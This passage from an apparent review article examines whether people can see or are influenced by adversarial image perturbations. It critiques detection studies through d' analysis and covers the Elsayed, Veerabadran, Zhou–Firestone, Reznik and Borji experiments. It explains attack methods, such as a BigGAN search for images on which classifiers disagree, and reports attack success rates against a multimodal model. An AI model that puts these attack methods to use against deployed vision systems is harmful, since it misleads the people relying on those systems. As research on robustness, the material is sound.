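The study's results match the bottom row, an observer who can tell the images apart well but is cautious about calling an image altered. People correctly identified 98% of the clean images at 16/255 and 93.1% at 8/255, so the false-alarm rates were 2% and 6.9%. The d' values are about 1.85 and 0.88. In a forced choice between an altered and a clean image, the same sensitivity would give about 90% correct answers at the larger budget and 73% at the smaller one. Accuracy would therefore be well above the usual 75% threshold at the larger budget and close to it at the smaller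 one.

The paper's claim that 58% of the altered images pass a human check therefore depends on how readily the inspector flags images. A d' of 1.85 implies that participants who flagged 20% of the clean images would have caught about 84% of the altered ones. A company that screens uploads could easily ask its staff to flag more images, for example by sending every doubtful one to a second check.

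These d' values are approximate because they are calculated from averaged rates and each person saw only 25 clean images. A 2% false-alarm rate is therefore one false alarm for every two people, and if the true rate were 4%, d' would be about 1.55. The paper reports averages over ten "user groups" and does not give the number of people in each. Even so, the data are much better evidence that people can see the changes than that they can't. Reducing the budget makes the attack less visible but also less effective. In the paper's comparison of budgets, the attack's success rate against GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, fell from 68% to 44%.

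The second study can't provide a false-alarm rate, because all its images were altered. People also had to select exactly half of the images. Since they selected 84% of those altered by the most visible attack, the rates for the other three attacks had to average only about 39%, however visible their changes were.

*IAP* reports an even lower figure for its own attack, 4.2% (about 12 of the 280 pairs that its 28 participants judged). Both that attack and the older one, which people spotted 94.5% of the time, changed only a square patch covering 14% of the picture. According to the paper, 82% of the participants were familiar with adversarial examples, so they knew what to look for.

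Because participants could also answer that both images looked clean, their correct picks should be compared with how often they wrongly picked the clean image. If they also did that about 12 times, they showed no ability to detect the patch, but if they never did, they saw it in a few pairs. The obvious patches from the older attack may also have made people more cautious about reporting a patch, because a faint irregularity seems minor after a glaring one.

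In a forced choice, people who truly saw the patch in 4.2% of pairs and guessed in the rest would be right about 52% of the time, but 280 answers are too few to confirm such a small effect. Even if exactly half the answers were right, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 55%. The study could then show that accuracy was within 5 percentage points of guessing, but not within 2.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* surveyed detection at several budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255, which is more informative than testing only one. Its participants flagged many more altered images at 8/255 than those in the M-Attack-V2 study did, and a bias toward answering "altered" may partly explain the difference. Four of the five versions of each bird photograph were altered, so people who noticed this had good reason to answer "altered" when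 unsure. In the M-Attack-V2 study, only half of the images were altered. Comparing the two studies fairly requires the false-alarm rates from both.

### What a sound study should report

The conclusion a study can support depends on what participants saw. If they saw the original beside the altered image, a null result would support the claim that people cannot see the change at all. If they saw only one image at a time, as in SCOOTER, it would support the weaker claim that the altered image does not look edited. Researchers should choose the design that matches the threat they are studying. Single images suit a study of moderators, who check uploads without the originals, while side-by-side pairs suit a study of photographers checking their own pictures.

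Viewing time and display can hide a change that people would otherwise see. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each image for one second, Göpfert and colleagues showed each pair for five, and SCOOTER had no time limit. A study should also state the size of the images on the screen and the viewing distance, or at least how much these could vary. SCOOTER asked people to set their screens to full brightness and turn off colour filters, but it could not control their screens' resolution. A laboratory study could control all of these conditions, though usually with fewer people.

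Researchers should publish the full instructions and report whether participants knew that some images were altered, what kinds of changes they were told to expect and what share of images they thought had been changed. They should also describe the participants' expertise and any training. SCOOTER's participants were mostly young, with a median age of 29, and many lived in South Africa, but no age group's average ratings contradicted the overall result. Specialists could still notice changes that these participants would miss, as a radiologist might when viewing an altered scan.

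Every study needs unaltered images, and researchers should report how often people flagged them as altered. Readers can then calculate d' from that rate and the rate for altered images. The study also needs some changes that people ought to notice, such as IAP's older attack or SCOOTER's damaged pictures. Without them, a finding of no difference could be due to tired participants or a poor screen.

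Researchers should choose and justify the margin before they collect data, then use it to set the sample size. They need enough different images as well as enough people, because a thousand answers about ten photographs are weak evidence about other photographs. They should also check individual images, since an attack can do well on average and still produce some obvious fakes. Fazlija and colleagues publish their rating software, analysis code and ratings of individual images, so researchers with a new attack can run the same test with 50 people.

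## Do people respond to adversarial images as networks do?

Adversarial changes push people's answers in the same direction as a network's, but only slightly. This effect is separate from whether people notice the changes. When people choose between two altered copies of a photograph, even a change of 2 levels out of 255 shifts their choices by about two percentage points, although they still name the object correctly. People can also guess some of the labels that networks give to meaningless-looking patterns, mostly when the other options are easy to rule out. On images built to make two networks disagree, people agree with each other much more than with any of the networks tested.

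### Cat or dog in a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise, and asked them to choose between two labels. Each session used one pair of categories: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a slight bias towards the wrong answer can measurably lower their accuracy.

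Elsayed and colleagues designed changes of up to 32 levels to fool ten networks at once. A change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one, and they hoped this would extend to people. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges of the picture, to imitate the eye.

Accuracy could drop simply because the change damaged the picture. As a control, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped change has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the object, and it altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the aligned change than with the flipped one. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the difference in the same data at 4 to 9 percentage points (95%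 interval), or 0.66 standard deviations.

In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs, which they would have had no reason to do if the change only spoiled the picture. The changes in this condition were slightly larger (40 levels). The bias was significant in fast answers but not in the slowest ones.

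A change of 32 levels can also cover up details that people need to tell a cat from a dog, and the flipped version may cover up different ones. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. Participants were wrong on 13.5% of the pictures with the aligned change and 8.9% of those with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original effect may therefore come from hidden details. This objection applies less to the condition with two wrong answers, because hiding parts of an aeroplane does not make it more like a dog than a cat.

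### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that included Elsayed, then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. People saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Both copies might show the same omelette, so the omelette itself could not decide the choice. Just under 400 people took part online in each of three experiments. The percentages are 95% intervals for how often people chose the copy that the networks favoured, averaged over all four sizes of change:

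| The two copies | Choices matching the networks | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 53–55% | One copy may just be sharper |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that change mirrored | 55–57% | The aligned change looks more distorted |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 55–57% | The question makes little sense |

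The third design is the most convincing because people answered two questions about the same kind of pair: which copy is more like a cat, and which is more like a truck. Someone who always chose the more distorted copy would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, scoring 50% overall. To score higher, they would have to choose differently depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks.

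People in the third experiment matched the networks on 52% of trials when the changes were only 2 levels. A network that Veerabadran and colleagues had not used to design the changes matched them on 85.3%. By the forced-choice formula, 52% corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.07, compared with 0.95 at the customary 75% threshold.

A bias this small can't be detected in one person's answers. Each participant judged 96 pairs. If these were evenly divided among the four sizes, each person saw 24 pairs at the 2-level size, and chance would typically move their score by about 10 percentage points. The 389 participants together gave about 9,300 answers at that size, which reduces the uncertainty to about half a percentage point. A study with a few dozen people would probably miss the effect, and it would count as negligible in an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

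### Why people still see the omelette

People can choose the adversarial image slightly more than 50% of the time and still name the object correctly almost every time. Suppose a person's evidence for "omelette" exceeds her evidence for "cat" by 5 units, where one unit is the size of the random variation in her evidence from moment to moment. An adversarial change adds 0.07 units of evidence for "cat". If she has to name the object, "omelette" is still 4.93 units ahead, so she will almost never say "cat". If she instead has to choose which of two copies, one altered and one not, looks more like a cat, the omelette contributes the same evidence to both, and they differ on average by only the added 0.07 units. She then picks the altered copy Φ(0.07/√2), or 52%, of the time.

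The results fit this account. People made few errors when they named single pictures, even with changes of 16 levels. Two of the researchers, Elsayed and Mozer, report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The adversarial change can, by contrast, affect a network's answer more than the object does.

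The result may not apply to every small attack. Veerabadran and colleagues designed the changes using six networks together and made them withstand random rotation, rescaling and shifting, because participants would use different screens. Changes that work under all these conditions may contain more recognisable structure than those from an ordinary attack on one network. Participants also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, which may have encouraged them to look for faint cat-like marks.

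Another experiment suggests that such marks could be edges. At 16 levels, people judged changes designed on transformers to be closer to the target category than changes designed on convolutional networks about 60% to 63% of the time. The transformers' changes contained more edges, and people tended to choose the copy whose change had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. That is plausible, but at 16 levels a partial outline of the target object could produce some of the preference.

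### Guessing the label of a meaningless pattern

Some adversarial images contain no object. An algorithm repeatedly varies a pattern and keeps the versions that a network scores highest for a category, until the network classifies, for example, a blob of orange and yellow as a bagel with almost complete confidence. Researchers had described some of these "fooling images" as totally unrecognisable to people.

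Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. They ran eight experiments, with 200 participants in most of them. They counted how many people matched the network more often than guessing would predict, and found that between 81% and 98% did so. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated the average share of images on which a person chose the network's label:

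| Images and answer options | Guessing | People above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 62% |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Coloured static: eight images to match to a label | 12.5% | 81% | 29% |
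| Altered digits: nine wrong digits | 11% | 89% | 16% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: two labels | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 50% | 83% | 60% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who guesses will match the network on one image in 48 on average, so anyone who matched it on two or more counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on even half the images.

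An average agreement of 10% is about five times the guessing rate, so people get some information from the patterns. But the agreement was concentrated in certain images. One of these looked like a chain-link fence, which was also the network's label for it. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance.

The digits came from the attack by Papernot and colleagues, who had concluded that people could not perceive the changes. Zhou and Firestone asked people which of the other nine digits the network had output. People's answers matched the network's 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance, which suggests that people can perceive the changes and get a little information from them about the network's answer.

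### Harder answer options

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features such as colour to eliminate unlikely labels. For example, the network had labelled a picture of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", which is a reasonable guess if the alternatives are a penguin, a baseball and a computer keyboard. To test this, they gave one group of 100 people alternatives that could also contain an orange curve (a lighter, a missile and a table lamp). Another group of 100 got randomly chosen alternatives. Across ten such images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

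The experimenters chose competing labels that, judged by eye, also matched the images, and such hard alternatives will lower agreement on any ambiguous picture. But an ordinary photograph of a volcano would still be easy to label if the alternative were "table lamp". The comparison shows that these patterns suggest to people a group of possible objects rather than one in particular.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated the problem and, in one experiment, used the network's second choice as the alternative. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network was over 99% sure of its first choice, so its second choice isn't necessarily the alternative people would find most tempting.

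Their other four experiments varied the images:

- They took two patterns for each category, one that people had judged most like it and one least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the first group and below chance for the second, although the network was equally confident in both.
- They compared patterns made to fool networks trained on photographs with patterns made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits. With ten options, agreement was 26% for the photograph networks and close to the guessing rate of 10% for the digit networks.
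- They generated new static-like images and asked people to pick the one that showed a given object from a set of three. Agreement was at chance, and no single image was significantly above it.
- They used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Agreement was well above chance with random alternatives but slightly below it with competing ones.

The contrast between the "most like" and "least like" patterns partly reflects how they were chosen, because people's judgements determined which pattern went in which group. It still shows that a network can assign high confidence to an image that people would actively reject. Images that many networks agree on are a better test of whether people and networks recognise images in the same way, since they rule out quirks of a single network. Agreement among the networks made little difference to people's answers.

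### Looking like something and looking like the real thing

Zhou and Firestone compare these patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. They do not claim that people spontaneously recognise the patterns. A network's output cannot distinguish looking like a dog from being one, because the network must always choose from its list of categories. In their view, a person who has to choose a label is in a similar position.

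They also argue that a network's high confidence partly reflects the softmax step, which can turn a small lead into near-certainty. Treating people's choices as votes and sharpening them in the same way could produce a result that looks equally confident. This would bring people's answers closer to the network's only where the network's label gets the most votes, as it did for 75% of the static images. When people had 48 labels to choose from, their most common answer differed from the network's for 75% to 79% of the patterns, so sharpening those votes would give a confident answer that contradicts the network.

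Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the network's answer when the changes are spread thinly over a whole photograph, as with a panda that a network calls a gibbon. They suggest that this may be due to the limits of the eye rather than to people recognising objects differently from networks. Dujmović and colleagues object that some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but ignore.

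The 52% result from Veerabadran and colleagues complicates the first position, since a change of 2 levels did affect people's choices. But participants only had to choose which of two copies was more cat-like, which is much easier than finding the cat in a single picture would be.

### Images built to make two networks disagree

A person and a network can agree on most pictures simply because most pictures are easy. Pictures on which two networks disagree are more informative, because at least one of the networks must differ from any given person. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) applied this idea to handwritten digits and very small photographs. When an ordinary network disagreed with an adversarially trained one, people's answers tended to match those of the adversarially trained one. When two adversarially trained networks disagreed, people often could not recognise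 anything in the image.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, wanted images that people could still classify. They didn't adjust pixels directly. Instead, they searched through the pictures that BigGAN can produce, a network trained to generate photograph-like images from a list of numbers. For each image they assigned category A to one classifier and category B to another, and looked for the picture with the lowest value of:

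L = −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

Here p₁(A) is the first classifier's score for A, and p₂(B) is the second's score for B. L is about 0.2 if both scores are 0.9, but about 4.6 if one is 0.99 and the other 0.01. The search therefore succeeds only if the classifiers give different answers, each with a high score. In each round, a program generates 22 pictures, calculates L for each, and focuses the next round on settings similar to those that gave the lowest values. It needs the classifiers' scores but not their weights.

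The four classifiers were ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. They form six pairs. Reznik and colleagues assigned each classifier in a pair a different one of eight categories, such as lion, race car or container ship, which can be done in 56 ways. They ran at least eight searches for each combination of classifiers and categories and kept the three best images, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008.

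Sixty people each judged 168 images online with no time limit, so that ten people saw every image. They chose between the two assigned categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often different predictors matched an individual person's choice:

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to challenge that network | 48.6–51.3% |
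| Each of the four networks | Made to challenge two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further adversarially trained networks | All | 67.3% on average |
| Another person | All | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | Made to challenge a given network | 85.0–86.8% |

### What selection does to the scores

The way Reznik and colleagues chose the images forces people's average agreement with the networks to be 50%, so the figures near 50% don't show that people were guessing. On every image, one network's label is A and the other's is B. A person who must choose A or B agrees with exactly one of them, so the two networks' agreement rates add up to 100%. The average over all four networks must therefore be 50% whatever people answer, and the four published figures do average 50.0%.

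Selection would have the same effect on much better models. Even if two networks each matched people on 99% of ordinary pictures, a search that kept only the pictures they disagreed on would leave one of them wrong on each picture, and their average agreement with people would again be 50%.

The experiment could have shown that one network matched people much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose answers followed one of the four networks, with a realistic amount of variation. That network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on images made to challenge it, so the other three would have averaged about 38%. In the real experiment the four networks split evenly, so none is much closer to people than the others. Their scores were also similar on trials where people were certain of their answer, ranging from 48.0% to 52.6%.

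The 17 further networks better show how far adversarially trained networks in general differ from people. Nobody used them to generate or select the images, so nothing forced their average to be 50%. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. On average, it was 14 percentage points lower than the agreement between two people, and only a little over half as far above the 50% expected by chance. The 95% interval for the 14-point gap is 11.9 to 16.0, so the gap is unlikely to come from the particular choice of people and images.

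Some of the gap could still come from how the images were selected. At least one adversarially trained network gets each image wrong by human standards, and networks with similar training may share weaknesses. Reznik and colleagues left out seven networks that were too closely related to the original four, but the rest were also adversarially trained on ImageNet. No one searched for images on which two people would confidently disagree. Individual people may have weak spots of their own, but these are hard to find because the search would have to use one person's answers. The experiments on minimal images had the same imbalance.

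Among the 17 networks, those that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more. With so few networks, a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate relation remains possible.

### Adversarially trained networks can still influence people

Other experiments suggest that adversarial training makes networks more like people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*, found that images optimised on adversarially trained networks also shift human judgements. Reznik and colleagues accept this evidence and argue that it is compatible with theirs.

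An image change found using a network can shift a person's judgement towards "dog" if it increases her evidence for a dog, even if she and the network place the boundary between "dog" and "lion" differently. Suppose a series of pictures changes gradually from a lion to a dog, and a person's answer switches at the thirtieth picture while a network's switches at the seventieth. Moving along the series makes both more likely to answer "dog", but their answers differ for the 40 pictures in between. A search for controversial images would look for pictures in such a gap.

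Adversarial training also gives the network no direct guidance about most of those pictures, because it covers only changes of up to 4 levels to a training photograph, and BigGAN's images can differ from every training photograph by far more.

### Large changes that leave a network's answer the same

An attacker can also reverse the usual aim and change a picture so much that people no longer recognise the object in it, while the network still gives the right answer. The altered digits also left a network's answer unchanged, but people read them as different digits rather than finding them unrecognisable.

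Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, sets a minimum size for the change instead of a maximum. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels to keep the network's score for the correct category high. Whenever the picture's 2-norm distance from the original falls below the minimum, the algorithm pushes the picture back out to that minimum.

Borji's protocol for testing people shows one small CIFAR-10 photograph at a time and offers the ten possible categories plus "cannot tell". No one sees the same photograph at two strengths. Unaltered pictures serve as attention checks, and random noise with the same 2-norm serves as a control. So far there is only a pilot with five people, who gave 260 judgements. The second column below converts the norm into a root-mean-square change, in levels out of 255:

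| 2-norm | Typical change | People correct, altered | People correct, random noise | "Cannot tell", altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 23 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 37 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 55 | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 74 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

The attacked network, a ResNet-18, classified all the altered pictures correctly. At the largest change, people were right 8% of the time, or on one answer out of 12. If they had guessed among the ten categories instead of answering "cannot tell", they would have been right about 16% of the time. Even with so few answers, the difference between people and the network is far too large to be due to chance.

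The meaning of this difference is less clear. People did about as badly with random noise of the same size, so the pilot provides no evidence that the attack hides objects from people better than noise does. The network also had a perfect score only because Borji kept just the pictures on which it still gave the right answer.

Borji's other estimates of recognisability come from networks, which are poor substitutes for people here. VGG-11, trained separately on the same photographs, still recognised 48.5% of the pictures with the largest changes. On larger photographs, a second network's accuracy fell to about 1% or less as the changes grew. The effect is therefore largely specific to the attacked network.

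The algorithm chose the change because it supports the correct answer. The network therefore isn't simply ignoring the change, and may be finding evidence for "horse" in what people see as coloured noise, much as with the fooling images. Adversarial training did not prevent this. One adversarially trained network got 45% of pictures right under an ordinary attack, compared with 0% for the undefended version, but it still gave its original answer for every picture with the largest changes.
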